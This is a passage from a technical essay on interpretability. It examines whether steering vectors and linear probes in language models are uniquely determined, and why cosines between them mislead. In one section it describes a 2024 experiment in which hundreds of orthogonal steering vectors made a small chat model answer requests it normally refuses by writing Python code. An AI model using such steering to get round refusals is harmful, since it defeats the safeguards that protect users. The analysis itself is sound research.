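Venkatesh and Kurapath suggested that the results for scores and logits differ because v moves the logits coherently, for instance towards formal words, while a random addition produces scattered changes that average out. This is a plausible reason for trait scores to stay the same, but it doesn't require a null space, and even if it is right, the two vectors are not equivalent by the logit test.

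### How the claims changed between versions

Venkatesh and Kurapath claimed in an abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference, under the earlier title *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, that perpendicular additions retain 95 to 100 per cent of the original steering efficacy. In the current abstract, they claim "near-equivalent efficacy" without giving a percentage. Such a percentage is meaningful only if it compares shifts from the unsteered model's score. If a trait score is 0.80 without steering and 0.84 with v, a vector that has no effect still reaches 95 per cent of the steered score.

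In the conference abstract, Venkatesh and Kurapath also claimed that steering vectors become identifiable under structural assumptions such as statistical independence or sparsity. In the current abstract, they only call for structural constraints. In the conference version, they acknowledged that the proofs needed strong conditions. For example, the proof for sparsity assumes that v has few non-zero coordinates and that J roughly preserves the length of every vector with few non-zero coordinates. They noted that neural network Jacobians typically do not have this property automatically.

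The estimated size of the null space changed even more. In an earlier version of their paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath assumed that 20 to 25 per cent of a random perturbation lies in the null space. The current version gives 94 and 86 per cent.

The earlier version also used a looser standard for equivalence. It tested formality, politeness and humour on four kinds of prompt: standard templates, new topics, new genres (such as emails and tweets) and safety-related requests. It scored the responses with simple word-based rules. The effect sizes between v and v + n ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, with a mean of 0.35, so none of the 24 conditions would pass the current threshold of 0.2. Venkatesh and Kurapath still described the vectors as largely equivalent, because 88 per cent of the effect sizes were below 0.5.

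The switch to trained classifiers may explain part of the later improvement. But in the current version's test across kinds of prompt, the effect size still reaches about 0.7 for two traits on ordinary prompts like those used to extract the vectors. That is conventionally a medium to large effect, and it's difficult to reconcile with the averages of 0.12 and 0.13 in the main test.

### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors for writing code

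An older experiment, from 2024, found vectors that differ much more. A researcher searched for orthogonal steering vectors with the same effect in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. The search started from a vector of length 7 that, when added at layer 8, made the model answer in Python code, even when the prompt was a request it would normally refuse. That vector was trained, at a fixed length, to change later activations as much as possible, without specifying a behaviour in advance.

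The researcher then used gradient descent to train a second vector that reproduced the first one's effect on the activations at layer 16, averaged over the tokens of a prompt. After each training step, the algorithm removed any component along the first vector, which kept the two orthogonal. Each later vector had to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The new vectors could be any length.

More than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python. For roughly the first 700, the next-token probabilities were nearly the same as under the original vector, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence close to zero. This comparison used one prompt and one token position, but the researcher observed the same behaviour on other types of prompt. Later vectors were less reliable, and after about the 1,030th the model mostly refused the request or complied in ordinary prose. The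 search ended after 1,558 vectors, when the new ones shrank towards zero.

The new vectors had a length of around 20, compared with 7 for the original. When the researcher scaled some of them down to length 7, the model no longer produced code and refused as usual. The orthogonal vectors were therefore not interchangeable with the original at equal length.

#### The first-order account

One natural explanation is that all these vectors share a small component along a single direction that matters. Suppose that the tendency to write code depends, to first order, on the product of the steering vector with one gradient g. The squared cosines between g and any set of mutually orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1. If 800 orthogonal vectors have the same cosine with g, it can therefore be at most

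1/√800 ≈ 0.035.

At length 20, each vector then has a component of at most 0.7 along g. The original vector had the same effect at length 7, so its cosine with g is at most about 0.1. These values are small but possible. They imply that a vector pointing exactly along g would need a length of at most about 0.7, a tenth of the original's, to have the same first-order effect.

Random vectors also provide an easy test of the first-order account. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.022, so a cosine of 0.035 is only 1.6 standard deviations above zero, and about one random vector in 18 exceeds it. If the first-order account were complete, at least that share of random vectors of length 20 should make the model write code.

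The limit on the number of vectors becomes much stricter if each has to have a substantial component along g. At a cosine of 0.3, at most 11 vectors can be mutually orthogonal, because 12 × 0.09 is more than 1. But the limit depends on exact orthogonality. If u₁, …, u_N are unit vectors whose cosine with g is at least c, and whose cosines with each other are at most ε, then comparing the length of their sum with its component along g gives

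N²c² ≤ N + N(N − 1)ε, and so N ≤ (1 − ε)/(c² − ε),

provided that ε is less than c². Once ε reaches c², this argument no longer sets any limit.

That is the usual case in practice. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.3 with g and are otherwise random, their cosine with each other is typically about 0.3² = 0.09. Two steering vectors can therefore have the same effect through a shared component along g and still look almost unrelated.

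#### What averages of the vectors reveal

The first-order account fails when the vectors are averaged. Averaging leaves a shared component along g unchanged, so the average of several code vectors should produce code as reliably as each one does alone. But the average of the first two vectors worked only some of the time, the average of the first three made the model comply with the request in prose, and the average of the first 20 led to an ordinary refusal.

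This result is also evidence against the null-space explanation behind Proposition 1. If every vector equals v plus some vector in the null space, then so does their average, and it should have the same effect. So either the vectors found in this experiment don't all have this form, or some of them lie outside the range where the first-order approximation holds.

Whether an average works appears to depend on its length. The average of N orthogonal vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √N, so 20 vectors of length 20 have an average of length about 4.5. When the researcher multiplied the averages by √N to restore their length, the model wrote code again. The rescaled averages worked only some of the time for two other behaviours, posing a science or mathematics problem and complying with requests the model would normally refuse.

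A second-order effect could produce this pattern. Suppose that the logit for code grows with h₁² + h₂² + … + h_N², and that every hᵢ is zero before steering. Vectors of equal length along the N axes then all have the same effect. Their average has 1/N of that effect, and rescaling it to the original length restores the full effect. This toy example shows that many orthogonal vectors can have the same effect, though a threshold that steering has to exceed might also contribute to the pattern.

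The researcher considered two broader explanations. The first was that the model represents common behaviours redundantly, in many separate directions, which would explain why the search found more close matches for writing code than for a rarer behaviour such as answering as an alien species. But the researcher doubted that a model would need 800 copies. The second was that the long vectors push the activations into regions the model never reaches in normal use. One way to test this would be to measure whether the model's activations have large components along the new vectors when it writes code without steering.

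A reader of the experiment found that activations steered with different vectors at layer 8 become nearly collinear by layer 16. This mainly confirms that the training worked, because the objective rewarded matching activations at layer 16. But it also means the layers in between can turn perpendicular inputs into nearly identical results, which is one reason to compute cosines from the vectors' effects.

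*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found less interchangeability. Each new vector had to be orthogonal to the earlier ones, and accuracy fell with each one, so the later vectors were not full substitutes for the first. However, shifts injected at different layers looked alike by the last layer, as in the experiment with code.

### How large the equivalence classes have been shown to be

None of these experiments establishes a large equivalence class by the logit test. Venkatesh and Kurapath made only one logit comparison with vectors at a substantial angle. It found differences almost as large as the effect of steering, at least for formality in Qwen.

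The experiment with code is the clearest example of interchangeable vectors if we require only similar next-token probabilities. It found about 700 vectors with a cosine of exactly zero that gave almost the same probabilities as the original, though only on one prompt, and they were nearly three times as long as the original. Averages of these vectors usually fall outside the interchangeable class, so finding 700 of them doesn't show that the class has 700 dimensions.

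Classes of interchangeable steering vectors are probably large under the behavioural test, because a single average score constrains only one direction to first order. The experiments with perpendicular additions are consistent with this, but they don't establish how much vectors in the same class can differ, since the vectors may have been nearly identical or nearly ineffective. The best evidence that working vectors can differ widely is still Nguyen and colleagues' study of hint acknowledgement, despite the limits already described.

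A better experiment would take two vectors of equal length with a low cosine, confirm that each shifts the score well away from the unsteered model's score, and then compare the logits they produce on many new prompts. To test the null-space explanation, researchers would also have to compute J and add vectors from its null space to v. The right control would be to add random vectors of the same length to v, rather than replace v with them.

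## Probe directions that classify equally well

The cosine between probe directions is also ambiguous, but for different reasons. Steering changes the model's computation, so two steering vectors are equivalent if they affect the later layers in the same way. A probe only scores activations, so two probes are equivalent on a set of examples if they rank those examples in the same order. For any threshold on one probe's score, there is then a threshold on the other's that splits the examples the same way.

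### What the training data leave undetermined

Suppose we train a probe w on N activations with mean h̄, and u is a vector orthogonal to every centred activation hᵢ − h̄. Adding u to the probe changes the scores to

(w + u)ᵀhᵢ = wᵀhᵢ + uᵀh̄.

The last term is the same for every example, so it does not change the ranking, and the classifier's intercept (the constant added to its scores) can cancel it. The vectors u make up the null space of the centred data. Because the centred activations sum to zero, they span at most N − 1 dimensions, so the null space has at least d − N + 1. With 1,000 training examples from Llama-3.1-8B, the data leave at least 3,097 of the probe's 4,096 dimensions undetermined.

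As with steering vectors, the cosine between w + u and w − u can therefore take any value above −1, depending on the length of u, even though both directions rank the training examples identically.

This null space depends on the training sample rather than the model, unlike the Jacobian's. New examples usually vary along u, so a probe with a large component along u gives them noisier scores. Probes that are indistinguishable on the training examples can therefore perform differently on held-out examples.

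Perfect accuracy on the training set means little when N is at most d + 1 because, barring exact coincidences in the data, any labelling of the examples, even a random one, has a linear probe that fits it perfectly. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined six datasets at 28 layers each and found a linear classifier with no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases. They treat this count as approximate because the fitting algorithm did not always converge.

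### How the training method chooses

When the data don't determine a unique probe, the result depends on the training method. Ridge-penalised logistic regression minimises the average classification loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ is the strength of the penalty. Removing the probe's component along u leaves the classification loss unchanged, once the intercept adjusts, and makes the probe shorter. The solution therefore has no component in the null space of the data. Without a penalty, gradient descent on centred data leaves the component along u at its starting value, because the gradient has no component in that direction. If training starts from random weights, two seeds give probes with different components along u.

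Even with a ridge penalty, the probe's direction depends on how researchers scale the data. Many first standardise each coordinate, dividing it by its standard deviation, and convert the probe back afterwards. Suppose that the centred activations are all multiples of (3, 1). Ridge regression on the raw data gives a probe along (3, 1). Standardising turns the data into multiples of (1, 1), so the probe fitted to them is along (1, 1). Dividing its weights by the standard deviations gives a probe along (1, 3) in the original coordinates. Both probes rank every example identically, but their cosine is 0.6. The penalty removes the null-space component only in the coordinates used for the fit.

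The strength of the penalty matters as well. When λ is very large, the weights are close to zero and the loss is almost linear in w. If a share π of the examples is positive, the solution is approximately

w ≈ π(1 − π)Δμ / λ,

which points along the difference of means. When λ is very small and the data are separable, the weights become very long. An example whose score is on the correct side of the boundary by a margin m then contributes a loss of about e^(−cm), where c grows with the length of w. At c = 10, an example with a margin of 1 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a margin of 2. Only the examples closest to the boundary matter, and the probe approaches the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Logistic regression can thus return anything from the difference of means, to which every example contributes, to a direction that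 depends on a handful of borderline cases.

A sparsity penalty, which replaces ‖w‖² with the sum of the absolute weights, can produce a very different probe. Suppose 100 coordinates all carry the same signal, with one at a slightly larger scale. A ridge penalty spreads the weight almost evenly over them, while a sparsity penalty puts it all on the largest one. The cosine between the two probes is about 1/√100 = 0.1, but they again rank every example identically.

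### Directions with almost the same accuracy

More data shrink the null space, but many different directions can still be almost equally accurate. A common measure of a probe's accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If the scores in each class have a normal distribution with the same spread,

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), with d′ = wᵀΔμ / √(wᵀΣ_W w),

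where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and d′ is the distance between the two mean scores in standard deviations.

Suppose the data have two coordinates with uncorrelated noise. The class means are 2.33 apart along the first, which has a standard deviation of 1. The second has a standard deviation of only 0.1 and contains no information about the class. The best probe is (1, 0), with an AUROC of 0.950. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have an AUROC of 0.949, although the cosine between them is zero. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, and each still reaches 0.942. Putting weight on a coordinate that hardly varies barely lowers the AUROC, so small differences in the training data or the regularization penalty can determine how much weight a probe gives it.

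Gao and colleagues measured how much probe directions depend on such accidents. They used three models and six datasets, for 18 combinations and 768 layers in total. For each layer, they refitted the probe 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the training data, and averaged the absolute cosine between all pairs of the resulting directions. Their own method, RAPTOR, is a logistic probe with a ridge penalty λ. It tries 100 values of λ and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy, or the largest if several tie. They compared it with the same probe at a fixed penalty of one divided by the number of training examples, and with three other methods.

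| Method | Median stability (average cosine) | Mean accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.99 | 82.7% |
| GCS (averages over many directions) | 0.95 | 84.9% |
| RAPTOR (tuned penalty) | 0.90 | 86.6% |
| Logistic regression (fixed penalty) | 0.81 | 83.6% |
| xRFM (nonlinear) | 0.70 | 86.4% |

RAPTOR and xRFM were almost equally accurate, but their directions differed greatly in stability. The comparison is only approximate, because the accuracies cover six models instead of three and the xRFM directions are in standardised coordinates. Still, the choice of penalty clearly matters, since tuning it made the directions more stable in 15 of the 18 combinations.

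These cosines overstate how similar two probes from independent datasets would be, because any two of the 20 runs share about 80 per cent of their examples and therefore much of their sampling error. If a share c of a direction's squared length is signal, and the errors of two runs have a correlation of r, we should expect a cosine of about

c + (1 − c)r.

For a difference of means, r equals the overlap of 0.8, so a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to 0.95 between independent samples. If the same were true of logistic regression, RAPTOR's 0.90 would correspond to only 0.5. It can't be exactly true, because the formula gives no cosine below 0.8, and the fixed-penalty probes had cosines as low as 0.68 in one model. But independent datasets would almost certainly give a lower cosine than 0.90.

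The experiment compares two rules for setting the penalty, and Gao and colleagues use a theoretical model to explain how stability depends on λ more generally. The model assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and that one true direction determines the labels. The fitted probe has a component α along the true direction and a component σ orthogonal to it, and λ affects both. Two probes from independent samples then have a cosine of approximately

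α² / (α² + σ²),

which is 0.5 if the components are equal and 0.9 if α is three times σ. Accuracy in this model depends on the same ratio, α/σ, so the penalty that gives the most accurate probe also gives the most stable one.

That fits the comparison between the tuned and the fixed penalty, but not the rest of the table, where the difference of means is the most stable and the least accurate. This is probably because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a probe can gain accuracy by moving away from the difference of means.

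### Why the best probe tilts away from the class difference

With unlimited data there is a single best linear direction, apart from its length, as long as activations vary at least a little in every direction. To find it, we maximise d′. Rescaling w does not change d′, so we can fix wᵀΔμ = 1 and minimise the variance wᵀΣ_W w. At the minimum, the gradient of the variance, 2Σ_W w, must be a multiple of Δμ, the gradient of the constraint. Therefore

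w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹Δμ,

which is the Fisher discriminant. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other classifier has a higher AUROC, not even a nonlinear one. The logarithm of the ratio of the two class densities is then ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹h plus a constant, so ranking examples by this probe is the same as ranking them by how strongly they favour the positive class. Logistic regression converges to the same direction as the data grow.

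The Fisher discriminant points along Δμ only in special cases, such as when the noise is equally strong in all directions. Otherwise it tilts away from Δμ to cancel noise. The noise depends on the dataset, so the best probe does too.

#### Two datasets with the same class difference

Suppose that the class difference is Δμ = (1, 0) in two datasets, and that both coordinates have a variance of 1 within each class. In the first dataset the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of +0.9, and in the second −0.9. For the first dataset,

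Σ_W⁻¹Δμ = (1/0.19) × (1, −0.9),

so the best probe is along (1, −0.9). The second coordinate contains no information about the class on its own, but it reveals most of the noise in the first, and subtracting 0.9 times its value cancels that noise. In the second dataset the noise has the opposite relation, so the best probe is (1, 0.9). The cosine between the two probes is

(1 − 0.81) / (1 + 0.81) = 0.105.

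On its own dataset, each probe has a score variance of 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19, which gives a d′ of 2.29. On the other dataset, the last term becomes positive because the probe adds to the noise instead of cancelling it. This raises the variance to 3.43 and lowers d′ to 0.54.

| Probe | AUROC, first dataset | AUROC, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.9) | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.65 | 0.95 |
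| Δμ = (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The cosine of 0.105 reflects a real difference between the classifiers, since neither works well on the other's data. But the concept shifts the activations by exactly the same vector in both datasets, and multiplying each probe by its own dataset's covariance recovers that vector's direction. Truthfulness probes from different tasks could likewise have a low cosine just because the tasks differ in their noise.

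If we combine the two datasets in equal parts, the correlations cancel and the best linear probe is Δμ. Its cosine with each of the other two probes is 0.74.

Probes can also point in the same direction when the class differences do not. In a dataset with uncorrelated noise and a class difference of (1, −0.9), the best probe is also (1, −0.9). This probe has a cosine of 1 with the probe from the first dataset, but the two class differences have a cosine of only 0.74.

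#### The size of the tilt in language models

In real models the tilt can be larger than in this example. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They computed the directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the difference of means, and a smaller one corrects more strongly for the noise. The best probes were those with λ close to τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. They had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The cosine between the difference of means and the directions at the probe end of this range was only 0.25 to 0.46.

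Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than dimensions, so their estimated Σ_W had no inverse and they could not use the Fisher discriminant. As λ approaches zero, w_λ instead approaches the part of Δμ that is orthogonal to all the within-class variation in the sample. This direction gives every training example of a class the same score, so it looks like a perfect classifier on the training set. As with the null-space probes, this happens because the sample contains no within-class variation in that direction.

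The gain in AUROC on held-out examples is good evidence that the tilt at λ = τ uses real structure in the activations, not just peculiarities of the training sample. However, the held-out examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the noise had the same correlations. Sadeghi and Becker did not test the truthfulness directions on other data. There, part of the advantage could disappear or become a disadvantage, as in the example with two datasets.

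### Three methods applied to conflicting instructions

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a clear case of different probes doing the same job. They gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions, such as a system prompt that demanded JSON and a user message that demanded plain prose. They then trained probes on the activation at the last prompt token to predict which instruction the model would follow. The table gives the highest balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the two classes) for each of three methods.

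| Method | Best layer | Balanced accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 14 | 0.81 | 19% |
| Fisher discriminant | 26 | 0.97 | 3% |
| Logistic regression | 20 | 0.92 | 8% |

The absolute cosine, averaged over layers, was 0.022 between the difference of means and the Fisher discriminant, 0.069 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.296 between the Fisher discriminant and logistic regression. Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the three probes as "classification-equivalent" and as distinct normals to the same separating hyperplane. The second description can't be literally true, because all normals to a hyperplane are parallel.

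The accuracies don't support the first description either. The difference of means made about six times as many errors as the Fisher discriminant. If both probes classify the same balanced set of prompts, they must disagree on at least 16 per cent of them, since their accuracies differ by 16 points. They therefore fail even the coarsest test of equivalence, which requires two probes to give every example the same label.

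The difference of means may not detect how the model resolves the conflict. A classifier given no activations, only the type of conflict, the style of the two prompts and which instruction came from the system, had an accuracy of 0.80. The model follows the system much more often for some types of instruction than for others, so a probe can do well by recognising the type. The difference of means was only one point better than this baseline. On Qwen2.5-7B it reached 0.74 against a baseline of 0.75, and on gpt-oss-20b both scored 0.77. The Fisher discriminant was 16 to 20 points above the baseline in all three models.

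The very low cosine between these two directions is not surprising in itself. If activations vary κ times as much (in variance) in one direction as in another, the cosine between Δμ and Σ_W⁻¹Δμ can be as low as

2√κ / (1 + κ).

A cosine of 0.022 is possible once κ reaches about 8,000, which means the largest standard deviation is about 90 times the smallest. The two methods can therefore return nearly orthogonal directions from the same data, even with no estimation error, when the class difference lies partly along directions of very high variance and partly along directions of very low variance.

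The Fisher discriminant and logistic regression probes are closer to equivalent, but their accuracies still differ by five points, and they come from different layers. A fair test would fit both probes at one layer and count how often they give a new prompt the same label.

Two probes that passed this test might still classify other kinds of conflict differently. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained Fisher discriminants on one category of instruction in Qwen and tested them on another, the average accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, compared with 0.68 within a category. The drop could come from different noise in each category, as in the example with two datasets, or from a real difference in how the model represents the conflicts, and the accuracies alone can't show which.

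## Why probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object

A probe and a steering vector for the same concept are both lists of d numbers, so researchers often compare them by cosine or use one in place of the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that they are different mathematical objects, because they change in different ways when we express the same activations in other coordinates. (The hypothesis in the title is that models represent concepts as directions in activation space.)

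### How each one changes with the coordinates

Suppose that we replace every activation h with h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, and adjust the later layers so that the outputs stay the same. Steering used to produce h + αv. In the new coordinates this is

A(h + αv) = h′ + αAv,

so the steering vector becomes Av. A probe has to keep giving the same score to the same activation. Since

wᵀh = wᵀA⁻¹h′ = (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀh′,

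where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse, the probe becomes A⁻ᵀw.

For example, stretching the first axis by a factor of 3 multiplies the first coordinate of a steering vector by 3 and divides the first coordinate of a probe by 3.

| | Before the stretch | After the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector v | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Probe w | (1, 1) | (1/3, 1) |
| Product wᵀv | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine between w and v | 1 | 0.6 |

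The product wᵀv is the amount by which steering at strength 1 raises the probe's score, so it can't depend on the coordinates. The cosine divides this product by the lengths of w and v, which do depend on the coordinates. Because those lengths are always positive, changing coordinates can change the cosine's size but not its sign. If wᵀv is positive, A can be chosen to give the cosine any value above 0, up to and including 1.

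Even the sign of the cosine between two vectors of the same kind can change. The stretch from the recommender example changes the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, −1) from 0 to 0.8 if both are steering vectors and to −0.8 if both are probes.

Yao and colleagues prove that no fixed rule can turn each probe into a matching steering vector in every coordinate system. In two dimensions, suppose the rule turns the probe (1, 0) into the vector (p, q). Doubling the second coordinate of every activation leaves this probe unchanged, so the rule must still return (p, q). But the doubling turns a steering vector (p, q) into (p, 2q), so q must be 0. Adding the first coordinate of every activation to the second also leaves the probe unchanged, but turns (p, 0) into (p, p), so p must be 0 as well, and the rule can only return the zero vector. A useful conversion needs extra information, such as an inner product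 or the covariance Σ of the activations.

The two laws apply to ideal probes and steering vectors. Whether an extracted direction follows one of them depends on the method:

| Method | Result in the new coordinates |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | AΔμ, for any invertible A |
| Fisher discriminant | A⁻ᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ, for any invertible A |
| First principal component | The same direction in the new coordinates if A is a rotation, with or without uniform scaling; otherwise possibly an unrelated one |
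| Logistic regression with a ridge penalty | The same probe in the new coordinates if A is a rotation; otherwise the penalty has a different effect |

Rotations (including reflections) combined with uniform scaling are the only linear maps that preserve every cosine. If a matrix A preserves every cosine and e and f are perpendicular unit vectors, then A must keep e + f and e − f perpendicular, which requires Ae and Af to have equal lengths. This holds for every such pair, so A must stretch all directions equally. Other invertible matrices preserve only linear relationships, such as whether three directions lie in one plane.

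Scaling all activations by the same factor preserves the cosines between directions but changes their lengths, which matters when researchers steer with a probe's raw weights. If every activation were twice as large, a steering vector would double and a probe's weights would halve. Steering with those weights at a fixed α would then shift the activations by a quarter as much relative to their size. Yao and colleagues point out that Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method for making answers more truthful, avoids this problem. It scales the direction to length 1 and then multiplies it by the standard deviation of the activations along that direction.

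### How far apart a feature's two directions can be

A concept can have two different directions even in a single coordinate system. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, assume that an activation is a weighted sum

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where zᵢ is the value of feature i (such as whether the text is about cats) and aᵢ is its representation vector. A probe vector bᵢ recovers the feature if bᵢᵀh is close to zᵢ. For this, bᵢᵀaᵢ must be close to 1 and bᵢᵀaⱼ close to 0 for every other feature j. The probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but nothing requires it to be parallel to its own.

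For example, let the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" be (1, 0) and (3, 1). The probes that recover both features exactly are (1, −3) and (0, 1). Each probe has a cosine of only 0.32 with its own feature's representation vector. The representation vectors have a cosine of 0.95 with each other and the probes have a cosine of −0.95, so a researcher would conclude that the concepts are almost identical from the first comparison and almost opposite from the second.

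This is the same effect as the stretch. When the coordinates are the feature values z, the representation vector and the probe for "cat" are both (1, 0). After the matrix converts feature values into activations, the representation vector is still (1, 0), but the probe becomes (1, −3).

The example also shows that steering with a probe can change features other than the one we intend to change. Adding the representation vector for "cat" raises "cat" by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged, whereas adding the probe (1, −3) raises "cat" by 10 and lowers "happy" by 3.

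Language models may represent many more features than they have dimensions, in which case probes can recover them only approximately, and only when few are active at once. Garg and colleagues show that a feature's two directions can still be almost perpendicular. They start from unit vectors c₁, …, c_m, a\* and b\* that are all nearly perpendicular, and set

aᵢ = cᵢ + βa\* and bᵢ = cᵢ + βb\*.

Then bᵢᵀaᵢ is about 1 and bᵢᵀaⱼ is about 0, as required. The cosine between a feature's representation vector and its probe is about 1/(1 + β²), and the cosine between two different features' representation vectors is about β²/(1 + β²). At β = 3, these are 0.1 and 0.9, so each feature's representation vector is nearly perpendicular to its own probe and nearly parallel to the other features' representation vectors.

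When the probe is exact, bᵢᵀaᵢ = 1, so the cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ is 1/(‖aᵢ‖‖bᵢ‖), which is small only if at least one of the vectors is long. Garg and colleagues use this to show that if all the vectors have length at most γ and the recovery error is at most ε, the cosine is at least (1 − ε)/γ². If γ is 1, the two directions converge as the error approaches zero.

Longer probes are also more sensitive to evenly spread noise. If aᵢ has length 1 and its cosine with the probe is 0.1, the probe must have length 10, which makes its score ten times as sensitive to this noise as a parallel probe's score. A low cosine is therefore worth the added sensitivity only if the probe cancels other features or noise concentrated in certain directions. The theory shows what is possible but doesn't establish how language models arrange their features.

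### Which coordinate changes a transformer permits

We can choose any coordinates for a toy example, but a trained model has particular weights. The coordinate changes that matter are those we can compensate for by changing the weights, within the same architecture, so that every output stays the same. If a cosine differs between two sets of weights that compute the same function, it is not a property of that function.

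#### Queries and keys

Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query q = W_Q x from the current token's activation and a key k = W_K y from each earlier one, and the product qᵀk determines how much attention the earlier token receives. Now replace W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ⁻ᵀW_K, for any invertible matrix Λ. The new product is

(Λq)ᵀ(Λ⁻ᵀk) = qᵀk,

so nothing in the output changes. Queries change like steering vectors and keys like probes. The cosine between two keys can therefore differ between models that behave identically on every prompt.

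Most current models use rotary position embeddings, which restrict this freedom. These embeddings split the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position, so Λ must be compatible with all these rotations. Yao and colleagues show that, if every pair rotates at a different rate, the permitted matrices can only rotate and scale each pair separately. For a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128.

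But that is still enough to change cosines. The keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are perpendicular. If we triple the first pair of coordinates in every key and divide the same pair by three in every query, the cosine between these two keys becomes 0.8.

KeyDiff saves memory by discarding some of the stored keys based on their cosines with the other keys. Yao and colleagues note that it could discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function. They argue that these cosines can't explain the head's computation, though they don't dispute that KeyDiff works. They suggest comparing two keys by how much swapping them changes the attention scores on average, which is the same under both sets of weights.

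#### The residual stream

Most probes and steering vectors come from the residual stream, which permits much less. Consider a model with RMSNorm, and first move the learned scales of each normalising step into the weights that follow it. Then replace every activation h with Qh, where Q is a rotation. A rotation doesn't change the length of h, so RMSNorm divides by the same number as before. If we multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on the right, each layer receives exactly what it received before. If we also multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by Q on the left, each update f(h) becomes Qf(h), and

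Qh + Qf(h) = Q(h + f(h)).

We can rotate the whole residual stream without changing the logits. We can also scale it uniformly, because RMSNorm removes the scale, provided we rescale its constant ε to match.

In general, the next weights can't undo a stretch of the residual stream, because RMSNorm first divides each activation by its length. If we triple the first axis and let the next weights divide it by three, the activation (1, 0) reaches the layer at a third of its former size, because RMSNorm has already removed the tripling. The activation (0, 1) arrives unchanged. Weights that corrected both would distort (1, 1). The permitted changes are therefore exactly those that preserve cosines between residual-stream directions.

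In models with LayerNorm, the weights can also add the same constant to every coordinate of the residual stream, so cosines between steering vectors are reliable only after the mean subtraction described earlier.

Within one residual stream, we must use the same Q at every layer, because the residual connection carries each layer's input forward unchanged. Cosines between directions at different layers therefore also stay the same under any permitted change of coordinates. Yao and colleagues warn against assuming that two layers share coordinates just because their activations have the same number of dimensions. Even when layers do share coordinates, a direction may still have a different meaning at each.

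Some extraction methods depend on the choice of axes even though the model itself doesn't. In the earlier example, all centred activations are multiples of (3, 1), and ridge regression on standardised coordinates gives a probe along (1, 3). Its cosine with the difference of means is 0.6. If we rotate the model by 45 degrees, the activations become multiples of (1, 2), the same method gives a probe along (2, 1), and the cosine is 0.8. When we rotate this second probe back to the original coordinates, it points along (3, −1), which is perpendicular to the first probe, even though the two models compute the same function.

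#### The argument for a plain network

In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath change the coordinates of a layer that computes σ(Wh + b), where σ is a nonlinear function. They replace h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix. The layer's output stays the same, and a steering vector v becomes Av. They conclude that infinitely many pairs of weights and steering vectors are indistinguishable.

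Their layer has neither normalisation nor a residual connection, so the argument carries over only in part. It closely matches the case of queries and keys without rotary embeddings. In the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, A has to be a rotation, possibly with uniform scaling. At d = 4096 this still leaves more than 8 million free parameters, about half as many as an arbitrary matrix has. But A rotates all directions together, so Av and v can point in very different directions while the cosine between two steering vectors stays the same.

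The argument is incomplete even for a plain network, because the previous layer must also be able to produce Ah. If σ sets negative numbers to zero, as in many such networks, changing the previous layer's weights can reorder the coordinates of h and multiply them by positive numbers, but can't mix them arbitrarily.

### The geometry of one trained model

One objection is that training produces one set of weights, so the cosine between two keys is a fact about that model, even if other weights could have computed the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that it is a fact about the weights and the training procedure, not the function. A more general conclusion requires showing that the cosine is stable across random seeds and training runs, which they say researchers rarely do.

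I think this reply is right for queries and keys, where nothing else protects the cosine.

In the residual stream, the permitted changes preserve cosines, so the objection is hardly needed. The demand for stability still applies, because two training runs can produce different functions with different cosines. Null spaces and flat directions also still make cosines ambiguous, because they allow different vectors within a single set of weights.

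The cosine between a probe and a steering vector in the residual stream is thus well defined, but only an experiment can show whether a good probe is also a good steering vector.

### Where probing and steering work best

Sadeghi and Becker compared the two uses along the family of directions from the previous section,

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

which runs from a probe strongly corrected for noise to the difference of means. They measured λ in units of the average within-class variance τ, which is about 0.01 in their Llama model and several thousand in Gemma. This makes the family independent of the overall scale of the activations, because uniform scaling multiplies Σ_W and τ by the same factor.

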